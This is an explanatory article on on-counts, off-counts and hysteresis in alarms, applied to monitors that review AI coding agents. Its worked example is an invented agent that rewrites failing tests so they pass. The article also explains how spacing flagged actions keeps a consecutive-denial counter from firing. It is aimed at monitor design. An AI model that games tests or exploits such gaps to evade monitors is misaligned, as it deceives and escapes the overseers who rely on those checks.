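# Persistence Thresholds and Hysteresis in Alarms for AI Monitoring

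## What are on counts and off counts, and why do alarms need them?

A monitor that watches a machine, a patient or a computer program usually takes a reading, gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether there is a hazard, and repeats the process a moment later. Process plants, hospitals and data centres rely on such monitors, as do companies that deploy AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and visiting websites. Every monitor sometimes reports hazards that don't exist and misses real ones. If every report of a hazard sounded an alarm, every false report would too, so engineers commonly add a simple rule that decides when the verdicts should trigger the alarm.

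An alarm's *on count*, n, is the number of adverse verdicts in a row needed to raise the alarm. Its *off count*, m, is the number of clean verdicts in a row needed to clear the alarm. Both are *persistence thresholds*, which require a condition to last for some time before it changes the alarm.

A *cycle* is one check by the monitor. A *flag* is the monitor's result for a single cycle, before any alarm logic is applied. Each cycle is either flagged or unflagged. An *alarm* is the signal that alerts a person or triggers an automatic response, such as stopping the agent, once the alarm rule's condition is met.

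### A trace of twenty actions

Suppose an AI agent is repairing a program whose tests fail. After each action, a second model, the monitor, reads what the agent did and either flags it or lets it pass. The agent works properly for seven actions. From action 8 to action 16, it rewrites the tests to make them pass instead of repairing the program, and then it returns to proper work. Here is an invented run with n = 3 and m = 2. H marks the hazard, which the monitor can only estimate, and A marks the cycles after which the alarm is on.

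```
cycle         1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20
hazard        .  .  .  .  .  .  .  H  H  H  H  H  H  H  H  H  .  .  .  .
flag          0  1  0  0  1  1  0  1  0  1  1  1  1  0  1  1  0  0  1  0
on counter    0  1  0  0  1  2  0  1  0  1  2  3  -  -  -  -  -  -  1  0
off counter   -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  0  1  0  0  1  2  -  -
alarm         .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  A  A  A  A  A  A  .  .  .
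```

The rule is a small state machine with two states and a counter for each:

- While the alarm is off, the on counter rises by one at each flagged cycle and resets to zero at each unflagged one. When it reaches n, the alarm turns on and the off counter starts from zero.
- While the alarm is on, the off counter rises by one at each unflagged cycle and resets to zero at each flagged one. When it reaches m, the alarm turns off and the on counter starts from zero.

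The flags at actions 5 and 6 raise the on counter to 2, and the unflagged action 7 resets it to zero. After the hazard begins, the monitor misses action 9, so the count starts over and the alarm turns on at action 12. The alarm stays on when the monitor misses action 14, and it turns off at action 18.

With n = m = 1, the alarm would copy the flag. The same twenty verdicts would then raise six alarms, at actions 2, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 19. Three of those come when nothing is wrong. The other three belong to one episode, during which the alarm keeps clearing and restarting, which is called *flapping*, or *chattering* among process engineers. The two counts reduce the six alarms to one but delay it from action 8 to action 12.

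The on counter has a published form in work on oil pipelines, where "slugs" of liquid cause damaging surges of pressure. Patange, Chidambaran and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines*, run a classifier on sensor readings every five minutes, with $\hat{y}_t = 1$ when it predicts a slug at time t, and keep a run-length counter:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r_{t-1} + 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_t = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{y}_t = 0 \end{cases} \qquad r_0 = 0$$

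The alert is on whenever $r_t \geq \kappa$, and they suggest starting with κ between 2 and 4. The first negative prediction resets the counter to zero and ends the alert, so the formula alone has an on count of κ and an off count of 1. They mention hysteresis and a cool-down period as optional additions. In the trace above, an off count of 1 would have cleared the alarm at action 14, while the agent was still rewriting tests. The alarm would not have come back, because only two more flags follow before the hazard ends.

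The idea is older than that paper. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), on predicting which business cases will end badly, calls it "delayed firing" and treats the ordinary alarm as the special case κ = 1. Some recent monitors for language models use the ordinary alarm. The one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) raises its alarm at the first step where a safety signal falls below a threshold, so any protection against false alarms must come from how its designers set the threshold.

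### False flags and false alarms

A *false flag* is a flag on a cycle with no hazard. The *false-flag rate*, p, is the probability of a false flag on a hazard-free cycle. The *hit rate*, d, is the probability that the monitor flags a cycle when a hazard is present. A *false alarm* is an alarm that the rule raises when no hazard is present. False alarms depend on the counts as well as the monitor, whereas false flags depend only on the monitor. The trace has four false flags in eleven hazard-free cycles and no false alarms. This is a very poor monitor, used to keep the example short. With n = m = 1, the same four false flags would produce three false alarms, because two of the flags are on consecutive cycles and merge into one alarm.

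Even a good monitor produces many false flags when it checks often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which coding agents took 10,000 actions. A reviewing model looked at the 720 that reached outside the agents' sandbox, the closed-off area where they may work freely, and denied 7. If a monitor had checked all 10,000 and wrongly flagged one harmless action in a hundred, it would have produced about a hundred false flags. If every flag were an alarm, somebody would have had to look at each one.

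People who receive many alarms, most of them false, develop *alarm fatigue* and start to answer them late, carelessly or not at all. Permission prompts seem to have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic uses this result to argue for its own automatic reviewer.

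### Hysteresis in counts and in measured values

A rule has *hysteresis* when its conditions for turning on and off differ, so that its output depends on its current state as well as the current input. In the trace, the monitor flags both action 11 and action 15, but the alarm is off after action 11 and on after action 15. This hysteresis is based on counts, and it requires only a yes or no from the monitor.

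Hysteresis can also be applied to the measured value through a *deadband*, where the alarm starts at one level and clears only at a safer one. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents help run chemical processes, a high alarm with limit L and hysteresis h becomes active when the measured value reaches or exceeds L, and clears only after the value falls below L − h. A deadband can act on a single reading, but the reading must be a number, so it can't be used with a reviewer that answers only "allow" or "deny". With a numeric score, a designer can combine a deadband with on and off counts, as *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) does for an AI agent's health score.

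### The same two settings in industrial and IT software

Both counts have precedents in industrial alarms. OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data between industrial equipment and control software. The OPC Foundation's *5.8 Alarm model* lists OnDelay and OffDelay as optional properties of an alarm, each holding a length of time. The 2020 edition of IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* added them to match IEC 62682, an alarm-management standard. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* explains the on-delay with an electric motor, which briefly draws a large current when it starts. This normal spike shouldn't raise an alarm, but a sustained high current should. The off-delay keeps the alarm on when the value dips below the limit only briefly.

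IT departments set the same thing in checks. Elastic, a company that sells software for searching and monitoring computer systems, gives a timed example in *Alerts in Kibana Universal Alerting*. A rule tests the response time of an online checkout every five minutes, with an on count and an off count of 2:

| Time | Check | State |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | normal | inactive |
| 14:05 | slow | pending |
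| 14:10 | slow | active; the software pages an engineer |
| 14:15–14:45 | slow | active |
| 14:50 | normal | recovering |
| 14:55 | normal | inactive; the engineer gets a recovery notice |

An alarm is "pending" or "recovering" while one of its counters is partly full, so this is the two-state machine from above with names for the waiting periods. Elastic's *Alert delay in Kibana Universal Alerting* also recommends omitting the on count when any single breach deserves immediate attention and the added wait is intolerable. Elastic's *Recovery condition settings for Kibana Universal Alerting* describes an alert that never clears by itself, for cases such as a security investigation, where the problem may continue after the suspicious readings stop.

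Anyone who copies a count from one system to another should check what the number includes. In Elastic's configuration files, a pending count of 2 opens the alert on the third consecutive match, whereas in the checkout example a threshold of 2 opens it on the second. The same ambiguity arises when converting a delay to a count. If readings are five minutes apart, a condition that has held for ten minutes has appeared in three readings, at minutes 0, 5 and 10, but Patange and colleagues divide ten by five and get a count of 2.

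A cycle may also end without a result, so the state machine needs a rule for that case. Elastic's *Persistent breach detection in the experimental alerting system* describes an alarm that fires when processor use is too high in all ten of the last ten five-minute windows. If the monitored machine stops reporting for one window, the alarm does not fire because there is too little data to confirm persistence. This reduces false alarms, but it also means that a problem severe enough to stop the machine from reporting can keep the alarm from firing. Elastic shows how to loosen the condition to tolerate two missing windows.

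### Published counts for AI agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both state the on counts for their coding agents, and both chose 3 refusals in a row. In OpenAI's Codex, a reviewing agent approves or denies each action that would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that Codex aborts the turn (its current stretch of work) after 3 consecutive denials or after 10 denials in the last 50 reviews. Any review that does not end in a denial resets the consecutive count. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier reviews actions in "auto mode". Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation says that this mode pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in question, so a person's decision takes the place of an off count.

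In both products, a single flag blocks the flagged action, and the on count of 3 only determines when the software interrupts the whole run. Waiting for the third flag is therefore much less risky than it would be with a monitor that only watches, even if the agent can delete a database in one command. The danger comes from actions that the reviewer wrongly allows. These run, and in Codex each one also resets the consecutive counter, so an agent whose bad actions get past the reviewer every second or third time would never reach three flags in a row. The limits of 10 in 50 and 20 in total can catch that pattern.

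Anthropic's documentation adds that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing context about the user's infrastructure, so three flags in a row are often the same mistake repeated. An on count works well against isolated, random false flags, but much less well against a persistent error caused by missing context. There may also be no one to receive the alarm. When Claude Code runs non-interactively, it can't ask anyone for permission, and reaching the limit does not stop the run. The action stays blocked and the agent continues working.

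### Delay, missed hazards and the trade-off

*Detection delay* is the number of cycles from the start of a hazard to the alarm, counting both the first hazardous cycle and the cycle of the alarm. In the trace, the delay is five cycles, from action 8 to action 12. An on count of n makes the delay at least n cycles, unless false flags just before the hazard have already started the counter. The delay is longer if the monitor misses a hazardous cycle and the counter restarts.

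A *missed hazard* is one that ends, or does its harm, before any alarm. Papers differ on whether a late alarm also counts as a miss. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which deals with broken sensors, counts a fault as missed only if the alarm never comes. That suits a sensor that stays broken until somebody repairs it. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), on radio networks that also detect movement, uses a stricter definition. An event runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$, and a detection succeeds only if the first alarm falls between $t_0$ and the earlier of $t_1$ and a deadline $t_0 + D$. If the deadline is three cycles after the start, the alarm at action 12 in the trace is one action too late, so the hazard counts as missed. The stricter definition is the right one for an agent that can do lasting damage. Under it, some of the late alarms caused by a high on count are recorded as misses rather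 than delays.

Raising the on count, n, reduces false alarms but increases detection delay and missed hazards. Short hazards are the most likely to be missed. If n is 3 and a hazard lasts two cycles, a monitor that flags both cycles still raises no alarm unless a false flag falls just before or after them.

No setting is best for missed faults, delay and false alarms all at once, so researchers fix one of these measures before they compare rules. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* fixes the rate of missed faults and reports delay and false alarms. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) raises an alarm at the first step where an anomaly score passes its threshold. The paper fixes a *false-alarm budget*, the highest rate of false alarms that the designer accepts, and then looks for the best detection within it. *Sense Less, Miss Less* takes a similar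 approach, capping false alarms per minute of event-free time. Unless one measure is fixed, a claim that one rule is faster than another means little, because almost any rule gets faster if its designer accepts more false alarms.

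## How many false alarms does an on count remove, and what delay does it add?

A small on count can remove nearly all false alarms if the monitor's mistakes are independent, meaning that a flag on one cycle makes a flag on the next neither more nor less likely. For a monitor that flags each cycle independently with probability p, the mean number of cycles until n flags in a row is

$$E_n = \frac{p^{-n}-1}{1-p}$$

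When there is no hazard, p is the false-flag rate and $E_n$ is the mean wait for a false alarm. During a hazard, replacing p with the hit rate d in the same formula gives the mean detection delay.

### The wait for n flags in a row

Before the on counter can reach n, it has to reach n − 1, which takes $E_{n-1}$ cycles on average. The monitor then checks one more cycle. With probability p it flags that cycle and completes the run. With probability 1 − p it doesn't, the counter drops to zero, and the whole wait starts again:

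$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + (1-p)E_n \quad\Rightarrow\quad E_n = \frac{E_{n-1}+1}{p}$$

Since $E_0 = 0$, this gives $1/p$ for n = 1 and $1/p + 1/p^2$ for n = 2, and each further count adds one more term. The series sums to the formula above. With p = 0.05, the first three terms are 20, 400 and 8,000, so the mean wait for a false alarm is 20 cycles for n = 1, 420 for n = 2 and 8,420 for n = 3.

Oh, Park and Kim (2022), in *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k*, trace the problem of waiting for n flags in a row back to the time of Abraham de Moivre, the eighteenth-century mathematician. They derive a generating function, a single expression that contains the probability of every possible wait, and its slope at s = 1 is the mean given here. *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k* (2023) gets the same mean by dividing the probability that the wait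 is exactly 2n + 1 cycles by the square of $(1-p)p^n$. For the wait to be exactly 2n + 1 cycles, the last n cycles must be flagged, the cycle just before them must be unflagged, and the first n must not all be flagged. The probability of this is $(1-p)p^n(1-p^n)$, and dividing it by the square gives the mean.

The table gives the mean wait in cycles for some false-flag rates and hit rates.

| On count n | False alarm, p = 0.01 | False alarm, p = 0.05 | False alarm, p = 0.10 | Delay, d = 0.9 | Delay, d = 0.6 |
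|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 10,100 | 420 | 110 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1,010,100 | 8,420 | 1,110 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 101,010,100 | 168,420 | 11,110 | 5.2 | 16.8 |

Each extra count multiplies the wait for a false alarm by roughly 1/p, so extra counts help most when the monitor raises few false flags. Each extra count also magnifies the effect of an error in the estimate of p. If a designer chooses n = 3 and estimates p at 0.05, the expected wait for a false alarm is 8,420 cycles. If p is actually 0.10, the wait is 1,110 cycles, so false alarms come more than seven times as often.

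A false alarm often comes well before the mean wait of 8,420 cycles, because after the first few cycles it is about equally likely to start on any cycle. At p = 0.05 and n = 3, the chance of a false alarm is about 11% within the first 1,000 cycles and 63% within the first 8,420. *On the Number of Trials Needed to Obtain k Consecutive Successes* (Drekic and Spivey, 2021) gives closed formulas for these probabilities.

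The interval between alarms depends slightly on how runs are counted after an alarm. Oh and colleagues count runs of two in the sequence 011111000111 in three ways. Starting afresh after every pair gives three runs, counting each unbroken stretch of at least two gives two, and counting overlapping pairs gives six. An alarm with an off count of 1 stays on until the first unflagged cycle, so it follows the second method and would sound twice. The average time from the start of one false alarm to the start of the next is then $1/((1-p)p^n)$ cycles. For p = 0.05 and n = 3, that is 8,421 cycles, which is hardly different from the 8,420 when the count starts afresh after each alarm, but for n = 1 it is 21 instead of 20.

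### Why a weak monitor pays more for each count

Raising the on count from 1 to 3 makes false alarms about 420 times rarer at p = 0.05, whether d is 0.9 or 0.6. It also increases the mean detection delay, from 1.1 cycles to 3.7 at d = 0.9 and from 1.7 cycles to 9.1 at d = 0.6.

The nth count adds $1/d^n$ cycles of delay. This is close to one cycle when d is close to 1, but it grows quickly with n when d is lower, because one missed cycle resets the counter to zero. A monitor with d = 0.9 has a 73% chance of flagging three given hazardous cycles in a row, while one with d = 0.6 has a 22% chance. A longer run is more likely to include a miss, and a miss late in the run discards more hits. Going from n = 3 to n = 4 adds 1.5 cycles at d = 0.9 and 7.7 at d = 0.6.

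A timer delays an alarm by roughly its set time only if the monitor almost never misses. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, a doctoral thesis on alarms in process plants, disputes the common idea that a 10-second timer adds a delay of about 10 seconds. With one check per second, such a timer is an on count of 10, and the formula gives a mean delay of 10.6 seconds at d = 0.99, 19 seconds at d = 0.9, and 411 seconds (nearly seven minutes) at d = 0.6.

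### Hazards that end before the alarm

The delay formula assumes that the hazard lasts until the alarm sounds, but many hazards end sooner. The rule almost always misses hazards that last fewer than n cycles.

For a hazard of L cycles, with L between n and 2n, the probability of an alarm is

$$d^n\left[1 + (L-n)(1-d)\right]$$

The run of hits can begin on the first hazardous cycle, with probability $d^n$. It can also begin on any of the next L − n cycles, each with probability $(1-d)d^n$, because the monitor must have missed the cycle before it. A hazard this short cannot contain two separate runs, so the probabilities add. For five cycles with d = 0.9 and n = 3, the sum is 0.729 + 2 × 0.0729 = 0.8748, so the rule misses the hazard about 12.5% of the time.

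Longer hazards require a step-by-step calculation or the general formula in MathWorld's *Run*, which gives the probability of a run of at least a given length in a fixed number of coin tosses. The table shows the share of hazards that end without an alarm when the counter starts at zero.

| Hazard length | d = 0.9, n = 1 | d = 0.9, n = 2 | d = 0.9, n = 3 | d = 0.6, n = 1 | d = 0.6, n = 2 | d = 0.6, n = 3 |
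|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cycles | 1% | 19% | 100% | 16% | 64% | 100% |
| 3 cycles | 0.1% | 11% | 27% | 6% | 50% | 78% |
| 5 cycles | under 0.1% | 1.3% | 12.5% | 1% | 26% | 61% |
| 10 cycles | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 5% | 30% |

With d = 0.6 and n = 3, the monitor flags three cycles of a five-cycle hazard on average, but the rule misses most such hazards because the flags are usually not consecutive. Rules that require a number of flags within a window, rather than in a row, miss fewer of these hazards.

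Since an alarm after the harm counts as a miss, L should be the number of cycles before the harm occurs. If a misbehaving agent does its damage by its third action, the row for three cycles applies, and with an on count of 3 and d = 0.9, the alarm comes too late more than a quarter of the time. This miss rate can't be read from the mean delay of 3.7 cycles, so designers who know roughly how fast harm can happen should look at the missed hazards before the mean.

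### How process engineers calculate it

Industry standards for process plants recommend lengths for the on-delay, or *delay-timer*, according to the type of measurement. *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes* (Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni, 2017) describes these recommendations as guidelines that are by no means optimal for a particular process. To choose better values, engineers needed to know how each setting would affect false alarms and delay.

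*Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) calculates the delay with a Markov process, which moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. For n = 3 and an off count of 1, the process has three "no alarm" states, with the counter at 0, 1 or 2, and one "alarm" state. The probabilities take one set of values when the monitored system is healthy and another when it is faulty. The long-run share of time in each state then follows from standard theory.

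Xu, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Performance Assessment and Design for Univariate Alarm Systems*, worked with three measures for alarms on a single variable, and Adnan's thesis uses the same three, with a different name for the last:

- the *false alarm rate* is the share of time in the alarm state while the process is healthy;
- the *missed alarm rate* is the share of time without an alarm while the process is faulty;
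- the *averaged alarm delay*, or expected detection delay, is the mean time from the fault to the alarm.

To calculate them, an engineer needs the distributions of the measured value in normal and abnormal conditions, which determine p and d for any alarm limit. Xu and colleagues therefore also propose estimating the two distributions from recorded data by detecting changes in the mean.

With an on count of n and an off count of 1, the alarm is on exactly when the monitor has flagged each of the last n cycles. Adnan's formulas then reduce to $p^n$ for the false alarm rate and $1 - d^n$ for the missed alarm rate. At p = 0.05 and n = 3, the false alarm rate is 0.0125%, or one cycle in 8,000.

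The false alarm rate measures the share of time spent in false alarm, not the number of false alarms. In a plant that checks every second, a rate of 1% means 864 seconds of false alarm a day. That could be 864 one-second alarms or a single alarm lasting more than fourteen minutes, which an operator would experience very differently. Industry benchmarks usually count alarms. Adnan cites a survey in which the recommended average was at most 6 alarms an hour, while oil and gas plants had 36, petrochemical plants 54 and power plants 48.

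By the run-length formula, one sensor with p = 0.05 and one check per second would produce about 171 false alarms an hour with n = 1, 8.6 with n = 2 and 0.4 with n = 3. With n = 2, the false alarm rate is only 0.25%, but a single sensor still exceeds the benchmark for the average number of alarms, and a large plant has thousands of sensors.

The missed alarm rate also needs care, because it measures the share of cycles without an alarm rather than the share of hazards that go completely unnoticed. At d = 0.9 and n = 3, the alarm is silent for about 27% of the cycles of a long fault, but it fails to sound at all in only 0.5% of hazards that last ten cycles.

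Raising the on count alone, with the alarm limit fixed, can't reduce missed alarms. Every cycle that is in alarm with n = 3 is also in alarm with n = 2, so a higher on count can only add silent cycles. Tulsyan and colleagues state that a longer delay-timer reduces both false and missed alarms, which can happen if the designer also moves the limit or raises the off count. In an example in Adnan's thesis, raising the on and off counts together from 1 to 5 cuts both rates from about 25% to 1%. The mean delay grows from 0.21 samples to 7.66, but these delays look too short. A delay of 0.21 samples implies a hit rate of about 0.83, whereas a missed alarm rate of 25% implies 0.75.

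Unlike the simple formula, Adnan's delay formula accounts for the possibility that a false flag has already started the counter when the fault begins. Adnan counts an immediate alarm as a delay of zero, so comparing the result with the delays above requires adding one cycle. With that adjustment, Adnan's formula gives 3.66 cycles at p = 0.05, d = 0.9 and n = 3, compared with 3.72 from the simple formula. The difference is larger for monitors with many false flags. The mean delay gives little information about whether an alarm will meet a deadline. *Computation of Alarm Relevant Probabilities Using Geometric Random Variable Modeling*, a 2017 conference paper, derives the probability of each possible delay under an on-delay.

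### When false flags come in clusters

Adnan checked the delay formula against 2,000 simulated runs per setting, for two types of distribution, and found negligible differences. The simulated readings came from the distributions that the formula assumes, so the check confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether real readings are independent. Adnan acknowledges that independence is a somewhat restrictive assumption but considers it practical. Tulsyan and colleagues are more doubtful, pointing out that most work on alarm design assumes uncorrelated signals, while signals in real plants often have complex correlations, particularly where a controller reacts to the measurements and so influences the next ones. They propose simulating the process from a model of its dynamics and calculating the alarm rates from the simulation.

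Even simple clustering changes the results drastically. Suppose the false-flag rate is still 0.05, but after one false flag the next cycle brings another with probability a = 0.7. Of all false flags, 30% are the last in their run, so runs occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 per cycle, or one every 67 cycles. A run reaches length n with probability $a^{n-1}$, and the mean interval between false alarms is therefore

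$$\frac{1}{p(1-a)a^{n-1}}$$

For n = 3 this is 1/(0.015 × 0.49), or about 136 cycles. The formula for independent flags promised 8,420.

The next table compares the two monitors over 10,000 hazard-free cycles, in which each produces 500 false flags. Each entry is the expected number of runs of at least n flags, which equals the expected number of false alarms when the off count is 1.

| On count n | False alarms, independent flags | False alarms, clustered flags |
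|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 150 |
| 2 | 24 | 105 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 74 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 51 |

With n = 1, the clustered monitor has fewer false alarms than the independent one, because neighbouring flags merge into one alarm. But each extra count divides the false alarms by only 1.4 for the clustered monitor, compared with 20 for the independent one. The clustered monitor would need an on count of 15 to get the interval between false alarms above 8,420 cycles. If hits are independent with d = 0.9, that would raise the mean detection delay from 3.7 cycles to 39.

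False flags can cluster even when no verdict influences the next. For example, a monitor might have a false-flag rate of 1% on nine tasks out of ten and 41% on the tenth, with tasks of equal length. The average is again 5%, and the flags within each task are independent. With n = 3, false alarms still occur about once every 246 cycles, and nearly all of them come from the tenth task. The average p is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate when the monitor's accuracy varies this much between tasks.

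Process plants have a version of this problem, because many switch between operating modes with different normal readings. Afzal (2017), in *Data Driven Methods for Analysis and Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculates false alarm rates, missed alarm rates and delays for timers with separate settings in each mode. In one example, the on count is 2 in the first mode and 3 in the second. A designer of an AI monitor could similarly use a higher on count for the kinds of task where false flags are frequent.

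False alarms will probably cluster when a language model does the monitoring. At each cycle, the model typically reads the same instructions and history, plus one new action. If something in that text misled it earlier, such as an unfamiliar server name or a permission that the user gave elsewhere, the text is still there on the next cycle. The model's weights are also the same, so it is prone to the same mistakes. If the monitor always gives its most probable answer, repeated checks of an unchanged input return the same verdict, and three flags contain no more information than one. Clustering increases when an agent responds to a refusal by trying a slightly different version of the same action. The repeated blocks in Claude Code that Anthropic attributes to missing context are an example of errors with a shared cause.

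Misses during real hazards can cluster for the same reasons, which changes both the delay and the miss rate. In the extreme case, a monitor flags every cycle of nine hazards out of ten and no cycle of the tenth, so its average hit rate is 0.9. With n = 3, the alarm comes after exactly three cycles for the first nine hazards, a little faster than the formula predicts, and never comes for the tenth. The rule therefore misses 10% of ten-cycle hazards, compared with 0.5% if misses were independent. Lowering n would not help, because the monitor never flags the hazards that the rule misses.

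### Measuring run lengths before trusting the formula

A designer can use recorded verdicts to measure how much flags cluster. The verdicts should come from work that a person has confirmed to be harmless, and each task's verdicts should be kept separate so that a flag at the end of one task isn't counted in the same run as a flag at the start of the next. The designer then lists the length of every run of flags and calculates what share of runs continue after one flag, after two and after three.

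If the flags are independent, each of these shares is close to p. If the shares are all about the same but well above p, as with a = 0.7 in the example, the formula for clustered flags fits better. If the shares rise as the runs get longer, the data probably mix easy tasks with hard ones, and it is worth repeating the calculation for each type of task. In the example with the 1% and 41% tasks, about 34% of false flags are followed by another, rising to about 41% after two in a row.

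A simpler test is to shuffle the recorded verdicts many times and count the runs of at least n flags each time. Shuffling keeps p the same but breaks up any clusters. If the original recording has far more of these runs than the shuffled versions, the independent formula is too optimistic. Counting these runs in the original also gives an estimate, without any formula, of how many false alarms an on count of n would have produced.

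Estimating the false alarm rate takes a lot of data, because long runs of flags are rare when the rule works well. If 10,000 hazard-free cycles contain no run of three flags, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 3,300 cycles, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of one false alarm in 8,420 cycles takes about 25,000 cycles with no false alarms. Both figures assume that alarms are independent. If ten false alarms all come from the same task, they are closer to one observation than to ten, and the number of different tasks in the recording matters more than the number of cycles.

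The designer should measure the hit rate in the same way, using recordings of real or staged hazards. The designer should record both the average share of cycles flagged and the number of hazards that never received n flags in a row, because two monitors with d = 0.9 can differ greatly in the second number.

If the monitor is a language model, the designer can also test repeated checks directly. The designer submits the same action several times with the same context, then again with more context or to another model. If the verdict changes only when the context or model does, the on count should count only checks that differ in this way, because identical checks add delay without removing false alarms.

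## What does the off count do?

The off count keeps an alarm on when the monitor briefly misses a continuing hazard. For a monitor that catches nine in ten hazardous cycles, with an on count of 3, raising the off count from 1 to 3 cuts the share of time that the alarm is silent during a long hazard from about 27% to 0.3%. This does not delay the first alarm, because the off counter runs only while the alarm is on. However, all alarms, including false ones, take longer to clear.

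### The two-count formula

The run-length formula from the previous section gives the mean wait for n flagged cycles in a row, which turn the alarm on, and for m unflagged cycles in a row, which turn it off. In hazard-free time, the monitor flags a cycle with probability p and passes it with probability 1 − p, so the mean times that the alarm spends off and on are

$$T_{\text{off}} = \frac{p^{-n}-1}{1-p} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{on}} = \frac{(1-p)^{-m}-1}{p}$$

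The alarm alternates between the two states, so in the long run it is on for a share $T_{\text{on}}/(T_{\text{on}}+T_{\text{off}})$ of the time. Multiplying the top and bottom by $p^n(1-p)^m$ gives the share of quiet time spent in false alarm:

$$\frac{p^{n-1}\left[1-(1-p)^m\right]}{p^{n-1}\left[1-(1-p)^m\right]+(1-p)^{m-1}\left(1-p^n\right)}$$

When m = 1, this formula reduces to $p^n$, the false alarm rate from the previous section. Wang and Chen's 2014 conference paper on power-plant alarms, *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, gives the formula for equal on and off counts.

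During a hazard, the monitor flags a cycle with probability d, and the error is an alarm that is off. By symmetry, the share of a long hazard without an alarm is

$$\frac{(1-d)^{m-1}\left(1-d^n\right)}{(1-d)^{m-1}\left(1-d^n\right)+d^{n-1}\left[1-(1-d)^m\right]}$$

For n = 3, d = 0.9 and m = 1, this is 0.271/(0.271 + 0.729), or 27.1%. For m = 3, it is 0.00271/(0.00271 + 0.80919), or 0.33%. The table keeps the on count at 3 and varies the off count.

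| Off count m | Hazard without alarm, d = 0.9 | Hazard without alarm, d = 0.6 | Alarms per 1,000 hazardous cycles, d = 0.9 | Quiet time in false alarm, p = 0.05 | Mean length of a false alarm, in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 78% | 73 | 0.0125% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 51% | 8.8 | 0.026% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.33% | 27% | 0.9 | 0.039% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.003% | 5.3% | under 0.01 | 0.069% | 5.8 |

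At d = 0.9, raising the off count m by one makes the alarm last about ten times as long before it clears by mistake. It lasts 10 cycles on average at m = 1, 110 at m = 2 and 1,110 at m = 3. At d = 0.6, each increase makes it last only about three times as long, so a weak monitor needs a much higher off count to keep its alarm on for as long.

In quiet time, raising m from 1 to 5 increases the share of time spent in false alarm from 0.0125% to about 0.07%, but hardly changes how often false alarms start. One starts every 8,421 cycles at m = 1 and every 8,426 at m = 5. Nearly all of that interval is the wait for three false flags in a row, which doesn't depend on m.

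The off count has a much larger effect where false flags are common. The monitor discussed earlier has a false-flag rate of 41% on one task in ten. On such a task, with n = 3, raising m from 1 to 5 cuts the number of false alarms per 1,000 cycles from 41 to 18, because neighbouring alarms merge. But each alarm then lasts 32 cycles on average instead of 1.7, and the alarm is on for 58% of the task instead of 7%, so someone who counted only alarms would think the system had improved.

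The off count has almost no effect on detection delay or on hazards that end before any alarm. *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, a master's thesis by Naghoosi (2011), reproduces a delay formula from Adnan and colleagues that includes both counts. The off count affects the delay in that formula only because a false alarm may already be on when the fault begins. The chance of that is 0.07% at p = 0.05, n = 3 and m = 5.

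These figures assume that misses are independent. If one miss makes the next more likely, misses come in longer runs, and the off count has to be longer than those runs to keep the alarm on. Suppose the monitor still misses 10% of hazardous cycles, but 70% of misses are immediately followed by another. Then 1,000 hazardous cycles contain about 15 runs of three or more misses, compared with 0.9 for independent misses, and nearly all of those runs would clear an alarm with m = 3.

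### Flapping and how to measure it

When an alarm clears by mistake during a hazard, it usually comes back, which causes flapping. With n = 3, m = 1 and d = 0.9, a hazard of 1,000 cycles produces 73 separate alarms. Wang and Chen estimate that about half of the alarms plant operators receive are flapping alarms.

Flapping is worst when the monitor is as likely to flag a cycle as to pass it. If the monitor flags each cycle with probability d and both counts are 1, a new alarm starts on a given cycle with probability d(1 − d), which peaks at d = 0.5. Naghoosi found the same pattern in simulated sensor readings, where flapping peaked when the alarm limit was at the mean of the data and decreased as the limit moved away in either direction.

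ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard on alarm management, defines chattering as repeated switching "in a short period of time", but doesn't specify the period. As a first test, engineers look for alarms that repeat more than three times a minute, or about every 20 seconds. Other definitions that Wang and Chen cite imply periods of 6 or 90 seconds. An operator usually can't correct the process within any of these periods, so an alarm that clears that quickly has probably cleared by itself.

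Sandeep Kondaveeti and other researchers turned the rule of three a minute into an index. They measured the *run length*, r, which in this context is the time in seconds from the start of one alarm to the start of the next. If $A_r$ is the number of times that a run length r occurs, the index is

$$\psi = \frac{\sum_r A_r / r}{\sum_r A_r}$$

This score is the average of 1/r, where r is the number of seconds between one start of the alarm and the next, so short gaps count most. An alarm that starts every second scores 1, and one that starts every 20 seconds scores 0.05, which is the cutoff for flapping.

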